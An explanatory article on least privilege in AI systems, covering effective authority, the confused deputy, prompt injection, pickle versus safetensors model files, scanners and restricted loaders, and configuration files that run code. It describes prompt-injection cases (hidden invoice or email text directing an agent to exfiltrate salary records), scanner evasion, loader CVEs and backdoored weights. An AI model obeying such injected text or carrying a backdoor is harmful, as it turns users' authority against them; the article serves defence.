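# Least privilege in AI systems: fewer permissions, fewer components, and model weights kept apart from application code

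## How authority is spread across an AI system

Least privilege is the computer security rule that each program and user should have only the access rights needed for its task. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed it as one of eight design principles for protecting data on shared machines. Programs fail and attackers take them over, so limiting a program's access limits the harm it can do.

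Few organisations follow least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms, in which accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held, and a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more access than they needed. Neither figure is specific to AI, but companies now connect AI models to the same kind of accounts. A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. The software around it opens files and sends messages, so applying least privilege to an AI system means finding out what that software can access.

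### The parts of a simple assistant

In an assistant that answers questions from company documents, an employee types a question into a web page. The application code, which is the ordinary software that handles users, data and business rules, checks who the employee is and passes the question to the model with a list of tools. A tool is a function that the model can request by writing its name and arguments, and one of the tools here searches the document store. When the model requests a search, the application code runs it and adds the resulting passages to the model's input. The model then writes an answer. Engineers use the term "agent" for programs like this, in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools.

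The model is a set of files, called model artefacts: the weights (the numbers that training produced), a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into units. A model server loads these files and does the computation. The search tool accesses the document store with a credential, a secret token that gives its holder certain rights.

Suppose the team was in a hurry, so it gave the search tool an administrator's token and left in a mail tool from an earlier demonstration.

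| Part | Can read | Can change | Can contact | Rights the task does not need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model artefacts | Nothing, if they hold only data | Nothing | Nothing | Any ability to run code |
| Model server | Model files, all questions and answers | Its own disk, model files included | The office network and the internet | Changing model files; internet access |
| Application code | Accounts, chat history, stored tokens | Accounts, chat history | Model server, tools, sign-in service | Changing accounts |
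| Search tool | Every document | Every document | Document store | Changing documents; reading what the employee may not open |
| Mail tool | Text passed to it | Recipients' inboxes | Any address | All of them |
| Search credential | Every document, for any holder | Every document, for any holder | Document store | Administrator rights; a long life |

Some model file formats can contain code that runs when a program opens the file, and that code has all the permissions of the server that loads it.

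### Effective authority

Listing each component's permissions separately understates the danger, because components can act through one another. The model has no account on the mail server, yet it can cause mail to leave the company. Miller and Shapiro (2003), in *Paradigm Regained*, distinguish permission from authority. Permission covers what a program may do to things it can access directly, while authority covers every effect it can cause, including effects that other programs produce on its behalf. Karp (2026) gives an example in a mailing-list exchange. A user has permission to call a service, and if the service updates a database in response, the user has authority to make that update.

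Parkinson and colleagues turn this into a definition for agents. The effective authority of an agent at a given time is the set of operation and resource pairs that it can cause the system to perform, directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. In symbols:

E(a, t) = {(o, r) : agent a can cause operation o on resource r at time t}

For the hurried assistant, E contains (read, every document), (change, every document) and (send, any address). Least privilege requires that E contain nothing outside N, the set of permissions the task needs, which here is (read, documents this employee may open). The terminology also distinguishes a grant, the policy decision that confers permissions, from the credential used to exercise them. If an administrator deletes a grant from a policy file but an old token still works, E has not been reduced.

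Some authority in an AI system is easy to miss. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve another party's request to read it. The paper also counts influence in both directions when two agents exchange messages, because an agent that only receives tasks can still steer the sender through the results it returns.

Miller and Shapiro observe that one can always work out an upper bound on a program's effective authority from the arrangement of permissions alone, by assuming that every program is hostile. A tighter bound requires knowing how some of the programs behave. Engineers can read a short piece of application code and rely on it to refuse certain requests. They cannot rely on a model in this way because nobody can predict its behaviour, so its effective authority has to include everything it can reach. Only the ordinary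 code between the model and those resources can tighten the bound.

Two Unix commands that copy a file show how application code can limit a model's authority. The command "cp" receives two file names as text, so it must run with access to every file the user might name. When the user instead runs "cat" with its input and output redirected, the command shell opens the two files and passes them to "cat", which needs no access to any others. A search tool that takes the employee's identity from the model's output resembles "cp". If the application code fills in that identity instead, the model's output cannot substitute another employee's.

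### Six principles from 1975

Applying least privilege alone would remove the assistant's mail tool and its right to change documents. Five more of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles apply to what remains.

Economy of mechanism means keeping the protective parts of a design small and simple enough for people to inspect, for example by using a tool that runs one kind of search instead of a general database client. Least common mechanism means sharing as little as possible between users. The single search token violates this principle because one theft exposes every department's documents. Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object, so signing in each morning is not enough. Fail-safe defaults refuse access unless a rule grants it, as an allowlist does by permitting only what it names. Separation of privilege requires two independent keys for a sensitive act, such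 as a request from the agent and the employee's click on a button the agent cannot press.

*Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, an article by the security testing company NCC Group, describes an unsafe default in AI products. Some developers let the model call functions and then add code to check whether each call is allowed. If they forget the check for one function, anyone can use it. NCC Group prefers to give the model's calls no permissions unless they carry the user's own session token, the credential a browser presents after sign-in, so that a call is refused if a developer forgets a step.

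The principles also conflict with one another. Every added check makes the system more complex, and giving each department its own model server reduces sharing but leaves more machines to maintain.

### Two ways to collapse a trust boundary

A trust boundary exists wherever data passes between parts of a system that people trust to different degrees. Microsoft's *Threat modeling part 1* gives the network and calls between processes as examples. It also notes that some simple programs, such as one that runs as the user and only outputs data, have no real trust boundaries.

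"Collapsing" a boundary can mean ending an exchange between more and less trusted parties, or removing the check on an exchange that continues. An engineer who deletes the mail tool also removes its connection to the mail server and the code that had to check addresses. No data crosses there any more, so there is less to check. If the engineer instead moves the search tool, its token and the model server into one process to save time on the network, the diagram also has fewer boxes. However, documents from outside suppliers now enter a process that holds the token, and there is no longer any point where a request could be refused.

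A boundary can also appear on a diagram without being defensible. User Account Control is the Windows feature that asks before a program gains administrator rights. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, Microsoft gave up on it as a boundary before it shipped, because an internal team had shown that it would not hold. Microsoft kept the feature anyway, and it still moved applications away from running as administrator.

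With agents, engineers may struggle to find anywhere to put the boundary. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that operates a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks is of little use, because the same click can open a page or delete an account. The paper describes one system, ceLLMate, that applies its rules to the web requests the clicks produce, where the meaning of the action is visible.

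### Bernstein's objection

Bernstein (2007), in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, disputes that least privilege makes a system more secure and calls the principle "fundamentally wrong". He wrote qmail, a mail server in use on more than a million machines, and in 1997 offered $500 for the first verifiable security hole in it. Ten years later nobody had found one. He attributes this record to qmail's low number of bugs and says that its privilege restrictions did not help at all.

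The objection rests on the idea of trusted code, the code that must work correctly for the system's security to hold. Untrusted code cannot violate the user's security requirements however badly it behaves. Cutting a program's privileges does not by itself make it untrusted. Bernstein's example is a helper program in the Netscape browser that looked up internet addresses. Researchers had confined it so that it could not access the local disk, which it did not need. An attacker who exploited a bug in it could still falsify every address the browser looked up afterwards and steal the user's web connections, so programmers had to fix the bug even with the confinement in place.

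A program that converts one JPEG picture into a bitmap can run inside a sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can reach) that lets it only read that picture and write that bitmap. A malicious picture might take complete control of the converter, but the attacker would gain only control of the resulting image, which anyone who supplies a picture already has. The sandbox therefore makes the converter untrusted code. It could not do the same for the Netscape helper, because the helper handled data from many sources and a bug let one source tamper with the rest.

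A program's privilege depends on which resources it can access, while the trust placed in it depends on what passes through it. Reducing one does not necessarily reduce the other, and can even increase it. Splitting an AI assistant into services with narrow permissions requires new software to issue and check tokens, all of which must be trusted. Merging the services removes that software but gives one program all their permissions.

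Even an assistant limited to one read-only search and a text answer has the same weakness as the Netscape helper, because a forged travel policy in the document store can distort its answer about the genuine one. Bernstein's remedy for programs that combine sources is to process each source separately and merge the results as late as possible. An assistant built this way would summarise each document in a separate run, so a forgery could spoil only its own summary. But employees would lose answers that draw on several documents together, which are a large part of what such an assistant is for.

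*Qmail retrospective* (2025) replies that limiting damage has value even when the bug still needs fixing. An attacker who crashes an online shop does less harm than one who steals its customers' card details. Colyer (2018), in a commentary on Bernstein's paper, accepts the overall argument but doubts the claim that least privilege brings a system no closer to security. Bernstein concedes that smaller privileges might reduce the damage from some holes, so the dispute is over how much that matters. The case for putting the effort into repairs is strong when programmers can find and fix the bug, but much weaker for language models, which have a flaw that nobody knows how to fix.

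### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Through prompt injection, text that a model reads can make it follow someone else's instructions. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where a user types the hostile text, from indirect injection, where an attacker plants it in a web page, a document or a tool's output. In the paper's example, an email from a stranger contains hidden instructions to gather sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them.

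Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a database treats hostile input as a command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains that this fix does not work for language models because they make no inherent distinction between instructions and data. A model predicts the next token, or unit of text, from everything it has received. The NCSC doubts that anyone will ever fully mitigate the problem, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. It advises designers to reduce the impact and says that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

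The agency wants designers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is led to misuse its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

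Hardy argues that the code for writing debugging output was correct until the staff gave the compiler its extra right. The compiler then held authority from two sources, the user and the company, and could not specify which one it was using for a particular write. Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file unless the user already had one.

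Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe prompt injection as a way for untrusted content to borrow a human's authority. They propose tracking who delegated authority to whom separately from where each piece of content came from. An email inbox shows why both records are needed, because an agent needs permission to read it and it contains text written by strangers. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) states the corresponding rule: "Context informs; grants authorize."

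Suppose a supplier uploads an invoice with hidden text telling the assistant to find salary records and mail them out. If the model decides what it may access, the supplier's text influences that decision. Training the model to refuse makes the attack succeed less often, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a monitor that blocks 99% of unauthorised requests leaves an attacker the other 1% to exploit. NCC Group concludes that a model should be trusted no more than the least trusted source in its input.

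If the application code attaches the employee's session token to every search, the model can still search for the salary records, but the document store will return them only if that employee is allowed to open them. The search succeeds for an employee in the payroll office, and the theft then fails only because the agent has no mail tool or other way to send the records out. Attackers commonly use a web link whose address contains the stolen data, which leaks as soon as the agent visits the link. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers have built systems to block this by stopping agents from automatically opening addresses that are not already publicly indexed.

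Narrow permissions do not protect against every such attack. Christodorescu and colleagues classify 11 real attacks by the security principles each one violated. In their classification, data theft through Microsoft Copilot violated least privilege, complete mediation and control of information flow. They attribute a prompt injection against ChatGPT Operator, a browsing agent, to uncontrolled information flow and human weakness, but not to a breach of least privilege.

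### Fixed and changing permissions

If the model should not set its own rights, something else must set them, either before the system runs or while it is running. Static configuration consists of settings, permissions and tool lists that people fix and review beforehand. Dynamic configuration can be changed, fetched or generated while the system is running. The advantage of static configuration is that the system runs with what reviewers approved. There is no such assurance when an agent fetches tool descriptions from outside servers, as it can under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools.

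A fixed set of rights that covers every task gives an agent more access than any single task needs. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires different rights. Nobody could have written either policy before hearing the request. By the second request, the model's input may also contain untrusted text from the page. Clearing that input before setting new rights is secure, but it discards what the agent has learned.

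*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for permissions whose scope adjusts as the task evolves, with explicit authorisation for any increase. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes computing the permissions once, when someone assigns the work. An agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is. The Frontier Model Forum still considers scoping permissions to tasks an open problem, partly because revoking access after every task works poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox each day. People asked to approve each increase may also do so too readily. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent.

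Automatically removing rights is safer than adding them. Application code can remove rights even when hostile text triggers the removal, because the usual harm is an unfinished task. NCC Group recommends that the model lose its sensitive functions as soon as untrusted data enters its input. Adding rights because of something the model has read gives the author of that text a say in who gets access. The design that Parkinson and colleagues propose allows temporary increases, but only within limits that the agent's owner has set in advance, and it forbids certain combinations of rights. Once a session has held the right to read untrusted text, the design counts this against new requests even after the right has expired, because the text may still be in the model's input. They have not yet tested how well this works in practice.

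## Model files that run code when opened: pickle and safetensors

Pickle, one of the most common file formats for models, lets the author of a file run code on the machine that opens it, even though a model server needs only the numbers in the file. Engineers have tried to prevent this by scanning files before opening them, restricting the program that opens them, or switching to formats that can hold only data.

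### How a pickle file rebuilds an object

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects. An object can be a single number or a whole model, with tables of weights inside layers. PyTorch, the leading framework for building models, uses pickle by default for saving and loading, according to its *Serialization semantics*.

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a pickle file as a program for a small interpreter inside Python. The interpreter runs the file's instructions one at a time and keeps intermediate results on a stack. Some instructions add a number or a piece of text to the stack. Others import a class (the definition of a kind of object) by name from an installed library, create an object from it and fill in the saved values. When the interpreter reaches the stop instruction, it returns the top item on the stack, which should be the finished model.

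Rebuilding some objects requires a function call. For example, if a table's weights are in a separate file, the pickle instructions can import a function that reads such files and call it with the file's name. The format does not restrict which functions the instructions can call. Python includes functions that run any command they receive as text, so the author of a pickle file can write instructions that call one of those instead.

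According to Python's *pickle* documentation, a pickle file stores functions and classes by name, without their code, so Python must find them on the machine that opens the file. This lets programmers fix a bug in a class and still load objects they saved earlier. The same page includes the warning "Only unpickle data you trust."

Any function that the file calls runs with the permissions of the process that loads it. In the hurried assistant, whoever made a pickled model could use all of the model server's access before the model produced any output, so testing its answers first would not protect the server. This is how the interpreter is designed to work, not a bug. Kellas and colleagues cite reports of files on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, that stole credentials or gave an attacker a remote command line. They also cite a study that found the rate of malicious uploads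 there rose fivefold in one year.

### What a safetensors file contains

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 so that people could share weights without this risk. A safetensors file has three parts. The first eight bytes hold the length of the header. The header comes next and is written in JSON, a simple text format for structured data. It lists each table's name, number type and shape, and where its numbers begin and end. The rest of the file contains the numbers.

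The saving example in Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* includes a table called "attention" with two rows and three columns. It holds six numbers, and a 32-bit number takes four bytes, so the table takes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes. If a file contained only this table, its header would be:

`{"attention":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}`

Written without spaces, the header is 65 characters long, which gives this layout:

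| Position in the file | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes 0 to 7 | 8 bytes | The number 65 |
| Bytes 8 to 72 | 65 bytes | The header |
| Bytes 73 to 96 | 24 bytes | Six numbers of four bytes each |

The whole file takes 97 bytes, or slightly more if the saving program pads the header with spaces. The offsets count from the start of the numbers, so a second table with two rows and two columns would run from 24 to 40. Because the header gives each table's position, a program can read one table without loading the others. It can also check that the shape and offsets agree before using the data. If the shape implies 24 bytes and the offsets span 30, the file is invalid.

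Safetensors has no instruction for importing or calling anything. An attacker could enter the name of a dangerous function as a table's name, but the loader would treat it as a label. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, call such formats data-based and formats like pickle code-based. GGUF, a format designed for fast loading of language models, is also data-based. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cites a security advisory about Keras, another framework, as evidence that pickle's problem affects any format that mixes data with executable logic.

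A safetensors file doesn't run code when opened because it contains only the model's tables of numbers. A pickle file can rebuild a complete model object, including unusual components that its author wrote. With safetensors, the code that arranges the tables into a working model must come from a library on the user's machine, so the engineer who installs the library chooses that code, rather than whoever made the file.

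### How much pickle remains

At ten points over about two years, Kellas and colleagues measured the formats in Hugging Face repositories (the folders in which people publish models) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. At the last measurement, in March 2025, 44.9% of 16,661 such repositories contained pickle files. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), citing an earlier study, reports that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years. Most of the 2.1 billion downloads were of repositories that also offered safetensors. The researchers found that 21% of models existed only as pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded, so a team that refused the format could not have used them.

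In a newer count, Qin and colleagues found pickle in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. This suggests that people publishing new models seldom choose pickle. It does not show that pickle's share fell from 44.9% to 9.3%, because the newer count leaves out all older repositories, many of which are still in use. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes safetensors as the default format for distributing models on its site, and the company is working with the PyTorch team on using it inside PyTorch.

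Some of the remaining pickle files are of no use to the people who download them. Authors who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle version in the repository. Kellas and colleagues also found language models whose weights were in a safe format but whose authors had added a pickle file of settings from a training run. The model runs without those settings, so a team can skip that file.

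### Scanners

A scanner examines a pickle file before anyone loads it and reports suspicious content. The simplest scanners use a denylist of functions that attackers are known to use. Such a list is always incomplete, because any installed package may contain another function that can run commands.

Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones. ModelScan, which uses a denylist, missed nine malicious models, five of which called functions that were not on its list. ModelTracer loads each model and monitors its requests to the operating system, but flags only four kinds of request. It missed 40 malicious models, including some that read or wrote files they did not need to access. The malicious set should have favoured scanners, since two earlier scanning projects had found 82 of the 84 models.

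Scanners do far worse against attacks designed to evade them. In *ShadowPickle* (July 2026), Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun planted harmful code in popular models to produce 3,000 malicious files. ModelScan and another scanner, PickleScan, detected none of them. A third scanner, Fickling, detected all 3,000 because it uses a very short allowlist, but it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models, so users learn little from its warnings. The researchers also uploaded sample files to Hugging Face, where five scanners check new models, and one variant passed all five.

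A scanner may also fail to reach a verdict. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, ran ModelScan on 135 groups of artificial test files that they had labelled malicious or harmless. Its verdicts were all correct, but they covered only 67 groups (49.6%). Of the groups without a verdict, 48 were malicious. A pipeline that treats "no finding" as "safe" would let all 48 through. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, it must instead refuse any file that the scanner could not finish checking. They also tested another scanner, ModelAudit, which caught all 70 malicious groups but raised an alarm for 60 of the 65 harmless ones.

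The scanners raised those false alarms because the harmless files contained unusual instructions for rebuilding objects, and such instructions could also run an attacker's code. Lan and colleagues counted the warnings as errors because nobody had put an attack in the files, but by the standard of least privilege, many were correct. However, some models use the risky instructions for legitimate purposes. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 popular files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found all of them harmless. Most were image-recognition models from the YOLO family, which need a general-purpose Python function, also used by attackers, to rebuild one of their parts.

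Qin and colleagues therefore built a scanner, DITTO, that checks how a file uses each function. It lets PyTorch or another framework open the file in the normal way and takes over just before any pickle instruction runs. Scanners commonly use their own code to find the pickle instructions, so they can miss some that the real loader would run, and DITTO avoids this problem. It then simulates the instructions, records each risky step without performing it, and passes the relevant steps to a language model, which classifies them as a likely attack or harmless. On a test set of 92 malicious and 959 harmless models, DITTO missed no attacks and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless ones. PickleScan's false alarm rate was 25.4% in a related test by the same researchers.

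These results are much better, but the language model reads text the attacker wrote, so prompt injection might get around it. DITTO also relies on PyTorch's allowlist to decide which functions need closer study, so an attacker who can tamper with something on that list might go unnoticed.

### Loaders that permit only named functions

A restricted loader opens the file but blocks any function or class that is not on its allowlist. It is fairly easy to build in Python because the pickle interpreter looks up names through a single method, which programmers can replace with a stricter one. Unlike a scanner, the loader does not have to recognise an attack, and it blocks even functions nobody has thought about yet, which a denylist would let through.

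PyTorch introduced its restricted loader, the weights_only mode, in 2022 and turned it on by default in version 2.6. The mode permits a small set of functions that ordinary PyTorch models need. Users can add to the list, but PyTorch's documentation notes that a file can then call the added functions while it loads. Each addition is therefore available to any file loaded later, and PyTorch leaves users to decide which additions are safe.

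To measure how often the restriction blocks models, Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a function that weights_only refuses. People had downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Some library developers therefore switch the restriction off in their own code. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this so that its models will load, and its users have to rely on scanners instead.

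The researchers' own loader, PickleBall, replaces the single allowlist with a separate one for each library. It analyses the library's source code to find which classes a model of the expected type can contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them. It keeps one list of names that a file may import and a much shorter list of functions that a file may call. If a file imports a name that isn't on the first list, PickleBall substitutes an empty placeholder and stops the program only if the placeholder is used. Many models load this way because the missing part is often a leftover from training.

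PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models (79.8%) and blocked all 84 malicious ones. The weights_only mode also blocked all 84 but loaded only 157 harmless models. Computing each library's list took 9 to 30 seconds, and enforcing it slowed loading by about 2%. Of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall refused, 36 belonged to one version of YOLO, mostly because those files refer to the same class by inconsistent names.

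Even these tailored lists permit more than the models need. For that version of YOLO, PickleBall permitted 1,816 imports where the models used 63, and 61 function calls where they used 11. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to cause harm, though they know of no such attack. An engineer must also specify the library and class of each model in advance. Pradhan and colleagues left PickleBall out of their tests because a hosting site with millions of uploads cannot do this for each one.

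The table combines the tests by Kellas and colleagues (84 malicious and 252 harmless models) with those by Pradhan and colleagues (3,000 of each).

| Tool | Method | Malicious missed, of 84 | Harmless refused, of 252 | Malicious missed, of 3,000 | Harmless refused, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner, denylist | 9 | 16 | 3,000 | 0 |
| PickleScan | Scanner, both kinds of list | Not tested | Not tested | 3,000 | 0 |
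| Fickling | Scanner, short allowlist | Not tested | Not tested | 0 | 2,834 |
| ModelTracer | Scanner, watches the model load | 40 | 0 | 319 | 0 |
| weights_only | Restricted loader, one allowlist | 0 | 95 | 961 | 54 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader, allowlist per library | 0 | 51 | Not tested | Not tested |

The weights_only mode rejected 38% of the harmless models in the study by Kellas and colleagues and under 2% in the one by Pradhan and colleagues, probably because the two studies tested different kinds of model. The first targeted libraries that define their own kinds of model, while the second used the most popular text generators, which rarely need anything unusual. Teams that work with language models can therefore leave the restriction on with little inconvenience, but it may prevent those working with image detectors from loading the models they want.

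### Flaws in the restricted loader

Researchers have found two serious bugs in weights_only, and the ShadowPickle study identified a limit of its design. Each failed in a different way.

In April 2025 Ji'an Zhou reported that a malicious file could run code even with weights_only mode switched on, although PyTorch's documentation had described the mode as safe. OSV (2025), a database of flaws in open-source software, reproduces the report. NIST's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025) lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and the affected versions as 2.5.1 and earlier. According to a comment in Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025), PyTorch still accepted an old file format that it could only load without restrictions, even when the user had asked for weights_only. The allowlist itself worked, but files in this format bypassed it, which violates the principle of complete mediation.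 Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw by refusing such files in weights_only mode, so users lost some compatibility with old files.

CVE-2026-24747 followed in January 2026, with a severity of 8.8. According to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the restricted loader did not properly check some pickle instructions, or whether the stated number of values matched the data in the file. A malicious file could corrupt the program's memory and might also run code that way. No allowlist could have prevented this, because the attack exploited the loader's own code and needed no forbidden function. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaws. A safetensors loader must also check sizes correctly, using the same kind of arithmetic as in the 24-byte example, but it has far less else to check because its files contain no instructions.

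In the ShadowPickle study, the weights_only mode caught all 2,000 malicious files in two of the three variants but missed 961 of 1,000 in the other, which works only if the victim has already installed a tampered Python package. Pickle files refer to functions by name, so the mode's allowlist approves names. If a package has replaced the code behind an approved name, the loader accepts the replacement too. Pradhan and colleagues added a check for tampering with the Python installation, which raised the loader's score on a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms by 19%.

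This finding is weaker than the miss rate suggests. Someone who can persuade a victim to install a tampered package can usually run code on their machine through that package alone, so the model file adds little to the attack. It helps the attacker hide the harmful instructions, because scanners approve the file. But some models come with a list of packages to install, and users tend to follow it without much thought. The researchers found such lists in 31 of the 3,000 most popular text-generation repositories. An engineer who reviews a model file therefore has to review its package list too.

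Libraries built on PyTorch can have their own loading flaws. Zero Day Initiative's advisory *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code* (July 2026) describes one in a popular collection of image models. The flaw allowed a malicious file to run code with the permissions of the process that opened it, and version 1.0.26 fixed it.

Based on the record, data-only formats such as safetensors are the best choice when a model is available in one. Restricted loaders are the next best option if engineers keep them up to date, and scanners are best used as an additional check. Converting a pickle file to safetensors can still run malicious code, because someone has to open the pickle file first. The safest place to convert it is a machine with no credentials and no network connection.

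### What a data-only file can still do

Attackers can also hide harmful behaviour in the weights themselves. A backdoored model works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase, and then behaves as the attacker intended. Its weights are ordinary numbers, so a safetensors file can store them like any others. Kellas and colleagues did not design PickleBall to stop this attack, and they recommend separate defences against it.

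The damage a backdoor can do depends on the software around the model. A backdoored model that sorts photographs can mislabel some of them, while one that runs an agent can trigger any action the agent's tools allow. Switching to safetensors removes the file author's direct access to the model server, but the author can still cause harm indirectly through the agent's tools, and only narrower permissions for those tools can limit that harm.

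The loader can also have bugs, since it has to process a header that a stranger may have written. Safetensors reduces this risk by capping the header at 100 megabytes and keeping the loader's job simple enough for people to check thoroughly. Kellas and colleagues cite independent security audits of the format. A sandbox could make a loader bug harmless, as with Bernstein's picture converter, because the loader only has to turn one file into tables of numbers. In practice, the loader usually runs inside the model server and shares its permissions, so a bug would be more serious.

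A safetensors file needs other code to turn its tables of numbers into a model, and the repository usually includes a configuration file that describes which parts to build. If a library lets that configuration file name the code to run, the repository's author can run code on the computer of anyone who loads the model, just as they could with a pickle file.

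## Configuration files that choose which code runs: NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok

In January 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described three libraries that let a model's configuration file choose which function to run. NVIDIA's NeMo is a framework for building many kinds of AI models. Salesforce's Uni2TS forecasts trends in data over time, and FlexTok, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, encodes and decodes images. Uni2TS and FlexTok accepted weights only in the safetensors format, as the usual advice recommends, but loading a model could still run an attacker's code.

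### From a configuration file to a function call

All three libraries used Hydra, a configuration tool that Meta maintains. Its function "instantiate" reads a piece of configuration and creates the object it describes. The documentation for Hydra includes this example:

```
optimizer:
  _target_: my_app.Optimizer
  algo: SGD
  lr: 0.01
```

The `_target_` line names a class, and the other lines give the values to pass to it. Hydra imports `my_app`, finds `Optimizer` there and calls it with those values. An optimizer is the part of a training program that adjusts the weights. A researcher who wants a different one can edit this file without changing any code.

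However, "instantiate" accepts the name of any function as well as any class, including the command-running functions that malicious pickle files call. According to Unit 42, the three libraries used "instantiate" only to create their own classes from simple values, and their developers appear to have overlooked what else it could call. Loading a model followed the same steps in each library:

1. The library opens the model's files and reads the configuration into a table of names and values.
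2. It passes part of that table to "instantiate" without checking it.
3. Hydra looks up the function that the configuration names.
4. Hydra calls that function with the arguments in the configuration and with all the permissions of the process loading the model.

As with Tymshare's compiler, Hardy's confused deputy, an outsider supplied a name as text and the program acted on it with its own authority.

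A NeMo model is an archive that holds a configuration file and the model's weights. In one version of the format, the weights are a PyTorch file, and PyTorch's allowlist limits which functions that file can call. The configuration file had no such limit, a flaw that Unit 42 dates to 2020 or earlier.

The problem in Uni2TS came from how it converted a single argument. The library builds on Hugging Face's shared loading code, which reads config.json and normally handles it safely. But that code also lets developers register their own function to convert a particular argument, and Salesforce registered one that called "instantiate".

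FlexTok could take its configuration from config.json or from the safetensors file, whose header can hold plain-text notes. It converted these notes into lists and numbers with a Python parser that cannot run code, then passed the result to "instantiate". The safetensors loader had correctly treated the notes as text, and FlexTok's own code then turned them into a function call.

### Plain values and fixed classes

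For models that use the classes in its main libraries, Hugging Face's shared code takes only simple values from config.json and passes them to classes that the programmers have fixed in advance. Written this way, the optimizer example would lose its first setting:

```
optimizer:
  algo: SGD
  lr: 0.01
```

The application code would now call "Optimizer" directly. If users needed a choice of optimizers, a programmer could add a short table that maps each permitted label to a class and rejects all others. Someone who tampered with the file could still set a useless learning rate or request a layer too large for the machine's memory, but could not introduce a new function.

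The configuration values change from model to model, but the choice of code is static, so reviewers can read the list of classes once and know what code any future configuration file can start.

### Checking names and checking what they refer to

Palo Alto Networks told the developers about the flaws in April 2025, and all three libraries had fixes by August. Each fix kept Hydra and added an allowlist. Hydra's own developers began by having Hydra check the name in the configuration against a denylist of dangerous functions.

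Unit 42 found this denylist easy to evade because a Python function can have many names. When one module imports another, the second module's functions also become available through the first. Hydra's documentation page *Target authorization rules* gives the example of the standard function "os.system", which runs operating system commands and which a program might also be able to reach as "my_app.compat.system". A denylist that contains only the first name does not block the second. Adding the second would not help much, since every installed package can create more names.

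NeMo's fix searches the whole configuration, including nested settings, for names of code to run. It compares the start of each name with an allowlist of packages (NeMo, PyTorch and some related libraries). A name that starts with "nemo" can still be an alias for outside code that is reachable through a NeMo module. NeMo therefore also imports whatever the name refers to and checks whether it belongs to an expected class and which module it really comes from. An alias for an operating system function fails because the function's real module is not part of NeMo.

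| Check | A listed function under its usual name | The same function through a NeMo module | A dangerous function that nobody listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist of exact names | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Allowlist of package names | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Allowlist of package names, then a check of the real function | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked, if it comes from outside the approved packages |

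The order of the two checks in the last row matters because importing a Python module runs its top-level code. A program that imported first could run harmful code before checking.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-23304* (2025), the public record of the NeMo flaw, lists every version before 2.3.2 as affected. Salesforce fixed Uni2TS on 31 July 2025 with an allowlist of modules. FlexTok's researchers had fixed their library in June with an allowlist of classes and added a warning to load models only from trusted sources.

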